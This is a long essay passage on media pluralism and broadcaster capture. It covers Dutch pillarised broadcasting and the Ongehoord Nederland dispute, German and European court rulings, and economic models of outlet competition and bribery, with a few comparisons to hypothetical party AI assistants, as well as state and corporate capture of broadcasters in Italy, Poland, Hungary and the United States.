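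Television began in 1951 with one channel, which the associations also shared, and they produced the news together. The national press agency, ANP, supplied radio bulletins, and from 1956 a joint foundation made the television news. In 1969 that foundation merged with its radio counterpart to form the NOS, which still makes the main bulletins. A VARA commentator could argue for a higher minimum wage and an AVRO commentator against it, but both audiences would have heard the same unemployment figures from the same newsreader.

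The Broadcasting Act of 1967 tied airtime to membership. An association with 100,000 members qualified for the smallest share, one with 250,000 got three times as much, and one with 400,000 got five times as much. Officials no longer had to judge which communities deserved airtime. But subscribers to an association's programme guide counted as members, and for decades only the associations could publish full listings, so some people surely joined to find out what was on.

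Counting members also works badly for small groups. Until 2016, Muslims, Hindus and Jews got airtime through religious organisations that did not have to recruit members. Rival Muslim organisations fought for years over who should hold the Muslim slot. A community that builds its own AI model would face the same question of who speaks for it.

### Why the country held together

Ordinary Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had little to do with each other. In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968), the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that the country was so stable despite these divisions because each group's leaders bargained constantly on its behalf.

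These bargains were modelled on a settlement of 1917, which gave the religious parties equal public funding for religious schools and gave liberals and socialists the vote for all men. Afterwards, leaders treated each community's convictions as non-negotiable, divided money and posts in proportion to each community's size, and settled the most difficult matters in private. The division of airtime fits this pattern, which worked only as long as followers accepted what their leaders had agreed.

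In 1954 the Dutch Catholic bishops told Catholics not to listen regularly to the VARA, the socialist broadcaster. The Catholic and socialist parties were governing together at the time and stayed in coalition for another four years, so separate audiences did not stop the parties' leaders from working together.

Lijphart's critics doubted that the bargains deserved so much credit. The philosopher Brian Barry questioned whether Dutch divisions would have led to serious conflict without them, and the political scientist Hans Daalder pointed out that the Dutch habit of compromise was centuries older than the pillars. We cannot know how the Netherlands would have fared with less cooperative leaders, but all three explanations, including Lijphart's, attribute its stability to something other than broadcasting. The Dutch case therefore gives little reason to think that group-tailored assistants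 would be harmless in a country whose leaders refuse to compromise.

### How the system opened

In 1964 a company began broadcasting commercial television from a platform in the North Sea, just outside Dutch waters. The authorities shut it down within months, and its supporters founded an association, the TROS, to apply for legal airtime. The governing parties could not agree whether to allow commercial television, and the cabinet fell over the dispute in February 1965. The Act of 1967 was the eventual compromise.

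The TROS grew quickly by offering light entertainment. Protestants who thought the NCRV had become too liberal founded the Evangelische Omroep, and Veronica, a former pirate radio station, joined the system in the 1970s. The older associations imitated the TROS so visibly that the Dutch coined a word for it, *vertrossing*. Competition for members made the broadcasters more alike, at least in their entertainment.

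Meanwhile the pillars were weakening. The three main Christian parties won 49% of the vote in 1963 and 31% in 1972. The journalist Herman Wigbold, who had worked for the VARA, thought television was a major reason. Until 1964 there was only one channel, so a family with a television saw every pillar's programmes. In Wigbold's account, Catholics discovered that socialists were not the dangerous atheists they had heard about, and liberals found orthodox Protestants less bigoted than they had supposed.

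That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it as carefully as economists have tested the effects of American talk radio. In the same years, church attendance was falling, incomes were rising, and the Catholic Church was reforming itself. Television may have sped up a change that was already under way.

### Ongehoord Nederland

New broadcasters continued to qualify under the membership rule, including Ongehoord Nederland (ON!), which the government now wants to remove. The journalist Arnold Karskens founded ON! for people who felt that public broadcasters ignored their views on subjects such as immigration. *Ongehoord* can mean both "unheard" and "outrageous". ON! recruited the 50,000 members that a newcomer needed and went on air in 2022. So did Omroep Zwart, whose founders wanted television to include more Black people and others it had neglected.

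Members can get an association on air, but it must then follow a journalistic code. The NPO, which coordinates the public channels, withheld 2.5% of ON!'s budget after its ombudsman found breaches of the code in 2022. It imposed a second sanction because ON! would not cooperate with the rest of the system. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe, reports that an advisory committee upheld that sanction after finding that ON! chose its own interpretation of the rules. NL Times' *Far-right broadcaster gets third fine in a year* (2023) describes a third penalty, of almost €132,000, after the ombudsman found that ON!'s news programme had "systematically violated" the code. The NPO then asked the government to withdraw ON!'s recognition, the Dutch equivalent of a licence. The government refused in December 2023 because ON! had promised to improve.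 The decision, as quoted by the Observatory, gave more weight to ON!'s interest in having the chance to do so.

DutchNews' *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* (2026) reports that the media regulator fined ON! in September 2025 for conflicts of interest and for ignoring editorial rules. The regulator also issued a penalty order against ON! for withholding records of how it had spent public money. In a July 2026 programme, ON! presenters agreed with certain remarks by Adolf Hitler. The regulator called the programme a turning point and told the media minister, Rianne Letschert, that it no longer trusted ON! to run its operations properly. ON!'s director accused the regulator of overlooking a year of improvements.

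Letschert announced on 8 September that she had no choice. She argued that the law obliges a minister to withdraw recognition once the regulator finds that a broadcaster structurally breaks the rules (Nieuws.nl, *Minister*, 2026). In her letter to parliament, she added that she cannot act alone and does not judge individual broadcasts or journalistic opinions (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Besluitvorming inzake aspirant-omroep Ongehoord Nederland*, 2026). A member of parliament later asked whether a clip that Letschert had called "reprehensible" had influenced her. She referred to the grounds in her September letter (Letschert, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen over het voorgenomen besluit*, 2026). In November the withdrawal was still only an intended decision.

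The formal grounds concern conduct that would be wrong in any broadcaster, whatever its politics, which is a good answer to the charge of censorship. The regulator made that answer less convincing by calling the July programme a turning point, since it had already fined ON! ten months earlier. Wynia's Week's *Een dreigend verbod van ON reikt verder dan ON alleen*, an opinion piece that calls ON!'s journalism dubious, argues that politicians who demand a ban confirm the broadcaster's claim that an elite wants to get rid of it. A company that hosted assistants for many groups would face the same accusation the first time it removed one, even if the reason was inaccuracy.

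### Four houses in place of eleven associations

The government also plans to end the route by which ON! entered the system. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2025) set out the reform in April 2025, and Letschert published a draft bill in September 2026. *Wetsvoorstel hervorming landelijke publieke omroep in internetconsultatie* (Schaap, 2026) lists the main changes. The eleven associations can merge into four broadcasting houses with fixed places, and membership numbers will no longer decide who enters or leaves. The NOS will absorb the NTR, a public broadcaster for education and culture. The new system should start in 2029.

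*Toekomst mediabeleid* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), an April letter to parliament, described the result as closed to new organisations but more open to new voices. Associations may keep a role, but a house could also show its roots in society in other ways, such as through online communities. This moves the Netherlands some way towards internal pluralism, because people who feel unheard will no longer be able to start their own broadcaster by collecting signatures and fees, and will have to persuade an existing house to make room for them.

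One practical reason for the change is the high cost of recruiting members. Dagblad010's *Letschert wil net als Kamer al iets doen aan ledeneis omroepen* (2026) reports wide support in parliament for relaxing the membership requirement even before 2029, to protect small broadcasters. But the Council for Culture, a government advisory body, has reservations about making the houses jointly responsible for cultural programmes, according to NPO Klassiek's *Reacties wetsvoorstel nieuwe publieke omroepbestel stromen binnen op laatste dag inspraak*. The same doubt applies to minority opinions, which no single house would have a duty to represent.

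ON! had not found a house by April. In its letter, the ministry said that every recognised broadcaster must be able to join one and proposed to put this in the law. If Letschert withdraws ON!'s recognition, it will lose that protection. Under the reform, ministers would lose the power to intervene in this way and the regulator would gain powers, according to Nieuws.nl's *Letschert* (2026).

### The German constitutional test

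The Dutch arrived at their mixture through political bargains. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court developed a legal test for when a legislature may rely on external pluralism.

The first case arose because Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government had set up its own company to run a second television channel. The states sued, and in 1961 the court stopped the plan. Broadcasting belonged to the states, it held, and the constitution's guarantee of broadcasting freedom meant that neither the government nor any one social group could control it. Frequencies were scarce and television was expensive, so only a few broadcasters could exist. Each therefore had to give all the significant groups in society, such as churches, unions and employers, influence on its governing bodies and a say in its programmes. This was internal pluralism, with the groups inside the organisation. (Later rulings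 limited how many politicians and officials could sit on such boards.)

In 1981 the court struck down parts of a Saarland law that allowed private broadcasting, because they did not do enough to secure a variety of views. The US Supreme Court had based the case for regulation in *Red Lion* on the scarcity of frequencies, but the German court reasoned that even with plenty of them, the market might not produce a full range of opinion. It added that if one group came to dominate broadcasting, this would be very hard to undo. A legislature could choose either internal or external pluralism. Under external pluralism, all the programmes together had to broadly match the range of opinion in society, and each broadcaster still had to inform people truthfully and treat others with a minimum of respect.

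The 1986 ruling, on a law in Lower Saxony, allowed private channels to meet a lower standard than public broadcasters. Private channels depend on advertising and therefore tend to neglect minority interests. The court accepted this as long as public broadcasters provided a comprehensive service that reached practically everyone. The legislature still had to give every current of opinion a chance to be heard on private channels and prevent any company from gaining dominant influence. Under a later agreement between the states, the law presumes such dominance when one company's channels have a 30% share of the television audience over a year.

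Allowing many outlets is not enough to pass the test. American talk radio had hundreds of stations after 1987, but conservative hosts so outnumbered the rest that radio alone could hardly have passed. Britain in practice comes closer to the 1986 arrangement, with the BBC as the general service and GB News as a slanted private channel, but it still falls short because no comparable channel leans left.

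Under the German reasoning, party AI assistants would be more acceptable if most people also used a good general one. But it would be harder to judge whether assistants together reflected the views of society than it is for television, because a regulator can list channels and watch them but would have to sample millions of private answers from assistants.

### *NIT v. Moldova*

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted a much stricter rule, a Moldovan law that required political balance in every channel's news. NIT was a national television channel that favoured the Communist Party, which went into opposition in 2009. After a series of lesser penalties for one-sided bulletins, the regulator revoked NIT's licence in 2012. The channel argued that the revocation violated its freedom of expression.

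In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the channel by 14 votes to 3. It held that judges should consider internal and external pluralism together. Lawpluralism's *NIT S.R.L. c. Repubblica di Moldavia* summarises the principle that one can make up for a lack of the other. A country with many independent channels therefore has less reason to demand balance from each, much as the German court had concluded.

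In the judgment, as quoted by Media Azi, the court conceded that Moldova's rule might seem "rather strict" but stressed that national frequencies were "very limited" before the switch to digital television. The case is therefore a weak precedent for rules on websites or AI assistants, which do not use such frequencies.

*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli* (2022) questioned whether so severe a penalty was proportionate and whether the procedure had enough safeguards. The concern is serious because, although NIT's bulletins were plainly one-sided, the rule let a regulator take an opposition channel off the air, and a government that controlled the regulator could have used it the same way. The judgment came exactly ten years after the revocation, so a channel that had won would still have missed several elections.

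### Shared forums and separate ones

Courts can decide which arrangements are lawful, but the older dispute is about which of them democracy needs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends shared media in *Republic.com* (2001) and *#Republic* (2017). His argument rests on four claims:

1. People who can filter what they hear will mostly filter out arguments they dislike.
2. People who discuss politics only with those who agree with them become more extreme.
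3. Shared experiences give citizens common topics and remind them that they belong to the same society.
4. Democracy requires citizens to weigh each other's arguments, and stability alone is not enough.

Sunstein concludes that citizens need some experiences in common and some encounters with material they did not choose.

Dutch history only partly supports the claim about filtering. The pillars made it easy to hear only one side, but the bishops' ban on Catholics listening to the VARA suggests that some of them wanted to. Many people evidently listened to other pillars' broadcasts for the music and comedy.

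The claim about extremism has experimental support. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie assembled about sixty people in Colorado, placing liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs in separate groups. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, most groups had moved further from the centre and their members agreed more closely. Yet decades of separate schools, newspapers and broadcasters did not push the main Dutch parties to extremes. The experiment had strangers talk for an afternoon, without the kind of leaders who, in Lijphart's account, had reasons to keep their Dutch followers moderate.

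The record is more favourable to Sunstein on shared experience. Even at the height of the pillars, the Dutch had common news and, for thirteen years, a single television channel, so the Netherlands is not an example of a democracy that managed without shared media. If Wigbold is right, the shared channel also helped people see their neighbours more accurately.

Sunstein's last claim gives him a reason to discount Dutch stability. The system kept the peace because citizens left political debate to their leaders, which was far from his ideal of citizens who deliberate together.

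In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that a common forum in an unequal society favours dominant groups because it uses their manners and vocabulary. Asking everyone to ignore differences in status does not remove them. Members of subordinate groups may struggle even to name what is wrong, so she says they need forums of their own, which she calls subaltern counterpublics, to work out their interests and find words for them. Her example is American feminism, whose journals, bookshops and conferences spread terms such as "sexual harassment" that women then used to change the wider debate.

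For Fraser, a counterpublic gives its members somewhere to withdraw and regroup, but also prepares them to address everyone else, so she does not defend permanent separation. Sunstein accepts much of this, including that discussion among like-minded people can bring out views that would otherwise go unheard. They disagree mainly about when the danger of extremism outweighs the benefit of separation.

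In the nineteenth century, when liberals dominated public life, Dutch Catholics and orthodox Protestants resembled the subordinate groups Fraser describes. Both gained influence through their own schools, newspapers and parties. Broadcasting cannot have been the cause, since the country had its first Catholic prime minister in 1918, seven years before the Catholic broadcaster KRO existed. The socialists are a better example of a group that broadcasting may have helped, because they entered the cabinet only in 1939, but nobody can say how much their broadcaster, the VARA, contributed to that.

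Fraser's argument requires that groups have a way to reach outsiders, and the broadcasting associations had one. The Catholic KRO had its own editors, but its programmes went out on channels that everyone received. Party assistants would not give groups a way to reach outsiders, because a Catholic would not hear a socialist's conversation with a socialist assistant.

A separate forum can also silence people inside it. The historian Siep Stuurman argued that the pillars served to keep workers and women under the control of their leaders, and the bishops' order of 1954 lends his argument some support. Fraser warns that some counterpublics are undemocratic. ON! poses a further problem for her theory, because its supporters say they are a neglected group and its opponents deny it. The membership rule let the Dutch avoid deciding who was right, but after the reform the people who run the four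 houses will have to decide.

### Outlets that specialise in what divides their audiences

Sunstein worries about people who avoid opposing arguments. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) shows that competition between outlets can do harm even if every outlet is truthful and every reader wants to be well informed. In its model, competing outlets report less on questions that matter to everybody and more on questions where people's interests differ. Each reader learns more about what matters to them personally, but collective decisions get worse.

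An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Half of the voters are employees and half own small businesses, and they must vote on a higher minimum wage. Its effect on the overall economy is worth +2 or −2 to everyone. Its effect on working hours is worth +3 or −3 to employees only, and its effect on sales is worth +3 or −3 to owners only. The three effects are independent, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. Each outlet can investigate only one effect, and each voter follows one outlet.

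A voter who learns about the economy can support the measure when the effect is +2 and oppose it otherwise. If that voter alone decided the outcome, this news would be worth ½ × 2 = 1. News about hours would be worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to employees and nothing to owners, or 0.75 on average. An outlet with no competitors therefore covers the economy. Everyone then votes the same way, and each voter gains 1 on average.

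Now a second outlet opens and covers working hours. It attracts the employees, who prefer news worth 1.5 to news worth 1. The first outlet is left with the owners, so it switches to sales, and neither outlet covers the economy. A quarter of the time, both groups vote yes and gain 3 each. When they disagree, a coin toss breaks the tie, and each group is as likely to lose 3 as to gain 3. The average gain falls to ¼ × 3 = 0.75.

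The loss grows with the number of groups. With nine equal groups, each with its own question and outlet, a group's vote changes the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 70 times in 256. The average gain is then 1.5 × 70/256, or about 0.41.

| Outlets | Value of the news if the reader alone decided | Average gain from the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| One, covering the economy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
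| Two, one for each group | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Nine, one for each group | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The example depends on groups of equal size. If employees were a slight majority, they would win every vote and gain 1.5 on average, while owners would gain nothing. Perego and Yuksel avoid this by letting interests vary in many directions, so that no bloc controls the outcome.

Competition can also worsen news more directly. In Jann and Schottmüller's model in *Manufactured Ignorance* (2025), readers start unbiased and want to know about the world and about what their neighbours think. Outlets deliberately report less informatively because this makes them harder to substitute for one another, which lets them charge more. Jann and Schottmüller suggest that fairness rules might help by limiting how far outlets can differ.

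Neither model describes Dutch broadcasting very well. The associations did not set prices for their news, and competition from the TROS pushed them towards the same entertainment. The example also depends on a limit that does not apply to an assistant, which can investigate the economy, working hours and sales in one answer. Its answers could still become specialised if employees ask only about hours and owners ask only about sales.

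A common news service alone would not fix the vote in the example. Employees who also learned about the effect on the economy would still vote according to the effect on their hours, because it is larger (3 versus 2). If Lijphart's leaders knew all three effects and passed the measure whenever the two groups' combined gain was positive, each group would gain 1.25 on average, more than with a single outlet. But one group would sometimes have to accept a measure that left it worse off by 1, trusting the other to do the same for it next time.

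## How broadcasters were captured in Italy, Poland and Hungary

In those two models, the competing outlets sometimes report too little, but nobody pays them to keep quiet. Real governments have often paid, pressured or taken over broadcasters to keep bad news from voters. It is unclear whether one impartial institution or many partisan outlets would resist this better. A government has only one set of managers to replace at a single institution, but a small partisan outlet may be cheaper to buy.

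### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, model a government that wants to hide a scandal. Every outlet has proof of it, and the government can privately offer each one a reward for suppressing the story. Outlets that report the scandal split the audience and the resulting income equally.

Suppose the story is worth €10 million to an outlet that has it exclusively, and staying in office is worth €30 million to the government. If there is only one outlet, the government pays it €10 million and still gains €20 million.

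With five independent outlets, the government has to pay each one €10 million to stay silent, even though each would earn only €2 million if they all reported the story. The government gains nothing unless all five stay silent, so an outlet that receives an offer can work out that the other four are being bought too. If it refused, it would be the only one to report the story and would earn €10 million. Silencing all five therefore costs €50 million, which is more than the office is worth.

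Besley and Prat's reasoning extends to a case they do not work through, in which five channels have one owner. The story is worth €10 million to the owner whether one channel carries it or all five do, because the channels would only take viewers from each other. The price of silencing all five therefore falls back to €10 million.

The form of payment matters as well. A cash bribe could land a minister in prison, while a helpful regulation may cost the government almost nothing. If τ is what it costs the government to give an outlet €1 of benefit, silencing everybody is worthwhile when

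n × τ × a < r,

where n is the number of independent outlets, a is the value of having the story alone and r is the value of staying in office.

| Outlets | τ | Cost of silencing all of them | Worth it for a €30 million office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | €10 million | Yes |
| Five, with five owners | 1 | €50 million | No |
| Five, with one owner | 1 | €10 million | Yes |
| Five, with five owners who depend on government favours | 0.2 | €10 million | Yes |

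Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless their governance protects them as the BBC's does, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. A government can more easily reward owners who have other businesses. Until 2003, for example, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and a government could please FIAT by building roads or restricting imports of Asian cars.

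Besley and Prat's evidence from 88 countries fits the model but is weak. Where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, and a leader who has been in office longer has also had more time to acquire newspapers. Peru provides more direct evidence. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

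Partisan outlets complicate the model. An opposition newspaper would want more than €10 million to bury a scandal about the government, because it also wants the government to lose. An earlier version of Besley and Prat's paper found that polarised media can be harder to capture for this reason. By the same logic, the governing party's newspaper would bury the story without being paid.

The opposition newspaper protects the public only if its reporting reaches people who don't read it. In the basic model, every voter learns of the scandal as soon as one outlet reports it. This assumption is reasonable where audiences overlap, as they did on the shared Dutch television channel. In a fragmented public, the government's supporters might never see the report, so the government could leave the opposition's outlets alone.

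### RAI and Berlusconi

In Italy, a 1975 law moved control of the public broadcaster, RAI, from the government to parliament, and the parties then divided its channels and jobs among themselves. Italians call this *lottizzazione*, after the division of land into building plots. The Christian Democrats had the first channel and the Socialists the second, and by the late 1980s the Communists had the third. This was external pluralism inside one institution, as in the Netherlands. However, party leaders bargained over the shares instead of basing them on member numbers, as the Dutch did. It was a poor way to choose journalists, but no single party controlled all of RAI.

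Corruption scandals destroyed Italy's main governing parties in the early 1990s. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the three largest private television channels, founded a party and became prime minister in 1994, and again in 2001. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) count ten years between 1994 and 2011 in which he controlled six of the seven national channels, three as their owner and three through the government.

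In April 2002, on a visit to Bulgaria, Berlusconi accused two well-known RAI journalists, Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro, and a comedian of making "criminal use" of public television. Within months RAI had taken both journalists' programmes off the air.

Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, examined how television news and its audience changed when the centre-right replaced the centre-left in Italy in 2001. News on public television moved to the right. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch it, while some left-leaning viewers switched to RAI's third channel, whose news had kept much of its earlier slant. These changes in viewing offset only part of the shift in content.

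So the count of six channels out of seven somewhat overstates Berlusconi's control. The old division of RAI had left a channel whose staff did not share his politics, and unhappy viewers could switch to it. But those who switched mostly disagreed with him already. Viewers who stayed with the first channel, without strong views or without noticing the change, got the new slant.

These viewers gained more choice between 2008 and 2012, when Italy replaced analogue television with digital, area by area, and the number of free channels rose tenfold. Barone and colleagues used the different deadlines to compare towns that had switched before the 2010 regional elections with towns that had not. They estimate that the switch reduced the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by between 5.5 and 7.5 percentage points, with larger losses in towns with older and less educated voters. Digital users watched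 the channels he controlled 19% less. The loss of votes is surprisingly large for a fall of only a fifth in viewing, so the estimate should be treated with the same caution as the American county studies. Still, it suggests that many viewers had not been correcting for a slant that was public knowledge.

Broadcasters can also slant coverage by leaving news out, as in Besley and Prat's model. *Panem et circenses*, a study of more than 20,000 hours of television news around Italy's 2011 financial crisis, found that political influence changed what public channels covered. The channels cut political news while Berlusconi's government was in trouble, hence the title, which is Latin for "bread and circuses". A rule that checks whether each political item is balanced would not catch this, because it applies only to items that are broadcast.

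### Public television in Poland

Polish law has long required public television to be pluralistic, impartial and balanced. In December 2015, weeks after winning a parliamentary majority, the Law and Justice party rushed through an act that ended the terms of public broadcasters' managers and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. The minister chose Jacek Kurski, who had worked on the party's election campaigns, to run the public television company, TVP.

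The following summer parliament gave the power of appointment to a new five-member National Media Council, with three members chosen by the Law and Justice majority. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the original act had wrongly bypassed the broadcasting regulator, which the constitution protects. The ruling had little practical effect because the new council was already in charge.

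TVP had a legal duty to be impartial throughout. International election observers concluded that it failed in this duty during the 2020 presidential race and served as a campaign tool for the incumbent, Andrzej Duda. He won with 51% of the vote. TVP's coverage could have decided a race that close, but nobody can show that it did.

Private television was harder to control. TVN, a large network with an American owner, kept criticising the government. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the owner to sell its majority stake, but Duda vetoed it after protests at home and pressure from Washington. Besley and Prat had suggested that foreign owners may be more independent because they owe the government less. In this case, the backing of a powerful foreign government also helped. Meanwhile, the state-controlled oil company Orlen bought the country's main group of regional newspapers.

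Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. The new government, under Donald Tusk, could not change the broadcasting law without Duda's signature, and could not rely on the National Media Council to replace managers it had appointed. On 19 December the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used the state's ordinary rights as a shareholder to dismiss the managers. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, and Law and Justice politicians occupied the company's buildings. When Duda vetoed funding for public media, Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let him run them through liquidators.

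The government argued that it could not use the usual procedure because the council's powers rested on an unconstitutional arrangement. The Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled with its own appointees, ruled against the government in January 2024, and the government ignored the ruling. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights also doubted that the takeover was legal, although it had criticised Law and Justice for years.

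TVP's output had been one-sided enough to justify new management. But a minister had again replaced the management overnight, and the next government could cite both takeovers as precedents. Viewers may be unable to tell a takeover meant to restore impartiality from one meant to end it, at least until they have seen the new programmes.

### Hungary: hundreds of outlets, one foundation

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and passed two media laws that year, which created a Media Council to regulate broadcasters. Parliament elected the council's members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, so Fidesz could fill every seat. The laws also moved the staff and property of public radio, television and the national news agency into a single fund under the council's chair. Public channels took their news from one newsroom. The news agency began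 to give its reports away, and small private stations that could not afford reporters had good reason to use them.

The 2010 law also required balanced news. Hungary thus had internal pluralism in law, but the people who enforced it owed their jobs to the governing party. The United States had a milder version of this problem when politicians of both parties tried to use the Fairness Doctrine against their critics.

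Fidesz then extended its influence over private media. Businessmen close to the government bought newspapers, radio stations and websites, and state bodies placed their advertising with them. In the model, this made τ very small, because taxpayers provided the reward. In November 2018 the owners gave more than 400 outlets to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA in Hungarian). They asked for no payment, which suggests they had not expected to profit from the outlets themselves. The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

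After 2018, Hungarians could still choose among hundreds of titles, including a local daily in every county. The merger made it official that these outlets answered to the same people, but it probably changed less than the figure suggests, because most of them already supported the government.

Fidesz nevertheless lost the election of 12 April 2026 to the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar. Some independent news sites and a large German-owned television channel had survived, and Magyar campaigned heavily on social media and in person. Control of most outlets was not enough to save an unpopular government. It may have kept that government in power longer, as Besley and Prat's model predicts, but one country's history is not enough to establish this.

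The private outlets collapsed quickly. Political Wire's *Orban's Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that hundreds of journalists at Mediaworks, the largest pro-Orbán publisher, had received notice by mid-June. The daily *Magyar Nemzet* dismissed half its staff and planned to appear weekly from August, and the news site Pesti Srácok dismissed all of its staff, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026). László B's *Széthullik a fideszes média, az utolsó megafonos is összepakolt már* (2026) reports that Megafon, which produced pro-Fidesz content for social media, closed its offices once the money ran out.

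Zoltán Tanács, a Tisza politician, said the owners had in effect admitted that Mediaworks was never viable on the market in that form (Bábel, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán a fideszes médiabirodalom összeomlásáról*). He was talking about his opponents, but the timing supports his claim, because outlets with a paying audience do not usually fail within ten weeks of an election.

Public media did not collapse by themselves, because they still had public money. On 23 June parliament passed a law to reorganise them by 145 votes to 39, with only Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, opposed, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). Sorbán (2026), in *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, sets out the main provisions:

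- The law immediately ended the terms of the Media Council and of the managers and trustees of public media.
- It replaced the old structure with two companies, one for radio and television and one for the news agency.
- A new Independent Public Media Board has nine members. The governing party nominates three and the opposition three, all for four years. Professional media organisations nominate the other three, for five years.
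- An 18-member council, with delegates from bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the historic churches, writes a charter for public broadcasting and reviews each year whether broadcasters keep to it.
- A Press Fund supports independent outlets, under the management of the media authority.

In July the main public news channel, M1, went off the air for almost four hours. It showed a black screen with an apology for having broadcast untrustworthy information, according to The Munich Eye's *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension*. Orbán called the suspension of news programmes "despotic" and told people to follow private media close to his party (Јаковљевић, 2026, *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма*).

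The International Press Institute, which defends press freedom, welcomed the law as a serious attempt to dismantle a captured system. But IPI's *Hungary* (2026) notes that the government submitted the bill on 12 June and passed it eleven days later without public consultation. Serdült's *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* (2026) found that the bill followed European practice in many details but left some rules that political appointees could abuse to undermine newsrooms. In November, Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) similarly criticised the reform for guaranteeing independence while centralising control.

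The choice of the public broadcaster's new head is the best evidence so far. The board picked Attila Kert, a Euronews journalist, by six votes to one, according to Teraz.sk's *Novým šéfom verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku je Attila Kert* (2026). The governing party nominates only three members, so at least half of Kert's votes came from members it had not nominated. Under the 2010 system, Fidesz had needed nobody else's agreement. A harder test will come when Kert's newsroom reports something that embarrasses Magyar. In August, Press.pl's *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie* described the recovery of the media as going only slightly more smoothly in Budapest than in Warsaw.

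### When the owner is a company

A private owner can capture broadcasters without government help. In 2017 Sinclair, a conservative-leaning American company, acquired 14 local television stations in ten markets. That brought its total to 193 stations in 89 markets, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

In *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news*, Martin and McCrain compared the stations Sinclair bought with others in the same markets, before and after the purchase. Anything that affected a whole city, such as a local election, should have affected both groups. Their data covered 743 stations and about 7.4 million news transcript segments, according to a blog post on the finished study (LSE, 2019).

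The acquired stations increased the share of news time spent on national politics by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter. Most of that time came from coverage of local politics, which fell by about 10% according to the earlier summary of the results. Martin and McCrain measured slant by how often the news used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. By this measure, the acquired stations moved to the right.

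Fourteen stations are a small sample, but the comparison within markets makes the result fairly convincing. The stations also lost a very small share of their viewers, which is hard to explain if Sinclair was giving audiences what they wanted. Sinclair had another reason to make the change, because running one national segment on many stations saves money, and its owners may also have preferred the new slant.

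Few viewers left, although they could have switched to a rival station in the same city. Perhaps many did not notice, since a station normally keeps its name and presenters when its owner changes. In Italy, by contrast, everybody knew that the government had changed.

In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) studied purchases by the three largest American station groups. All three increased advertising during the news, but coverage of local events and politics moved in different directions depending on the buyer. Viewers again barely responded. Concentrated ownership thus makes a station's output depend on one company's priorities.

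### Boards, fixed terms and independent money

Germany's limit on politicians in broadcasting councils came out of a dispute at ZDF, one of its two national public television broadcasters. In 2009 conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, against the wishes of ZDF's director. Two states then challenged the rules on ZDF's councils in the Federal Constitutional Court.

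In 2014 the court ruled that politicians, officials and others close to the state could hold at most a third of the seats on these councils and their committees. They had held about 44% of the seats on the larger council. The court also limited governments' influence over who fills the other seats, because the cap would achieve little if ministers could choose the independent members too.

Hungary's new board might not satisfy that rule, because parties nominate six of its nine members, although they could nominate people who hold no political office. The Hungarian design relies on the government and the opposition to check each other, while the German one tries to keep both in a minority. The Hungarian check is weaker when the opposition is weak or divided, as it was for much of Orbán's time in office.

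No German government has tried to take over ZDF since 2014, so the ruling has not faced a serious test. ZDF is also based on a treaty among all sixteen German states, which may protect it as much as the ruling does. Different coalitions govern the states, and all sixteen must agree to any change, so a party that wins one election cannot rewrite the treaty.

Fixed terms have a worse record. They are meant to let a director or regulator survive a change of government, but a parliament that cannot dismiss someone can often abolish the job. Poland's parliament ended the managers' terms by statute in 2015. Slovakia's went further in June 2024 and replaced the public broadcaster, RTVS, with a new one, STVR, according to International IDEA's *Parliament approves law to abolish current public broadcaster* (2024). The prime minister, Robert Fico, had accused RTVS of political bias. The change meant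 that RTVS's director could be replaced years early, according to European Interest's *Overhaul of Slovak public broadcast system a threat to media independence*.

Hungary's new government used the same device in 2026, for what most press freedom groups consider a better purpose. It did so because Fidesz's long terms for Media Council members had turned a safeguard into an obstacle. Members Fidesz elected in 2019 could have stayed until 2028, well after voters had removed the party.

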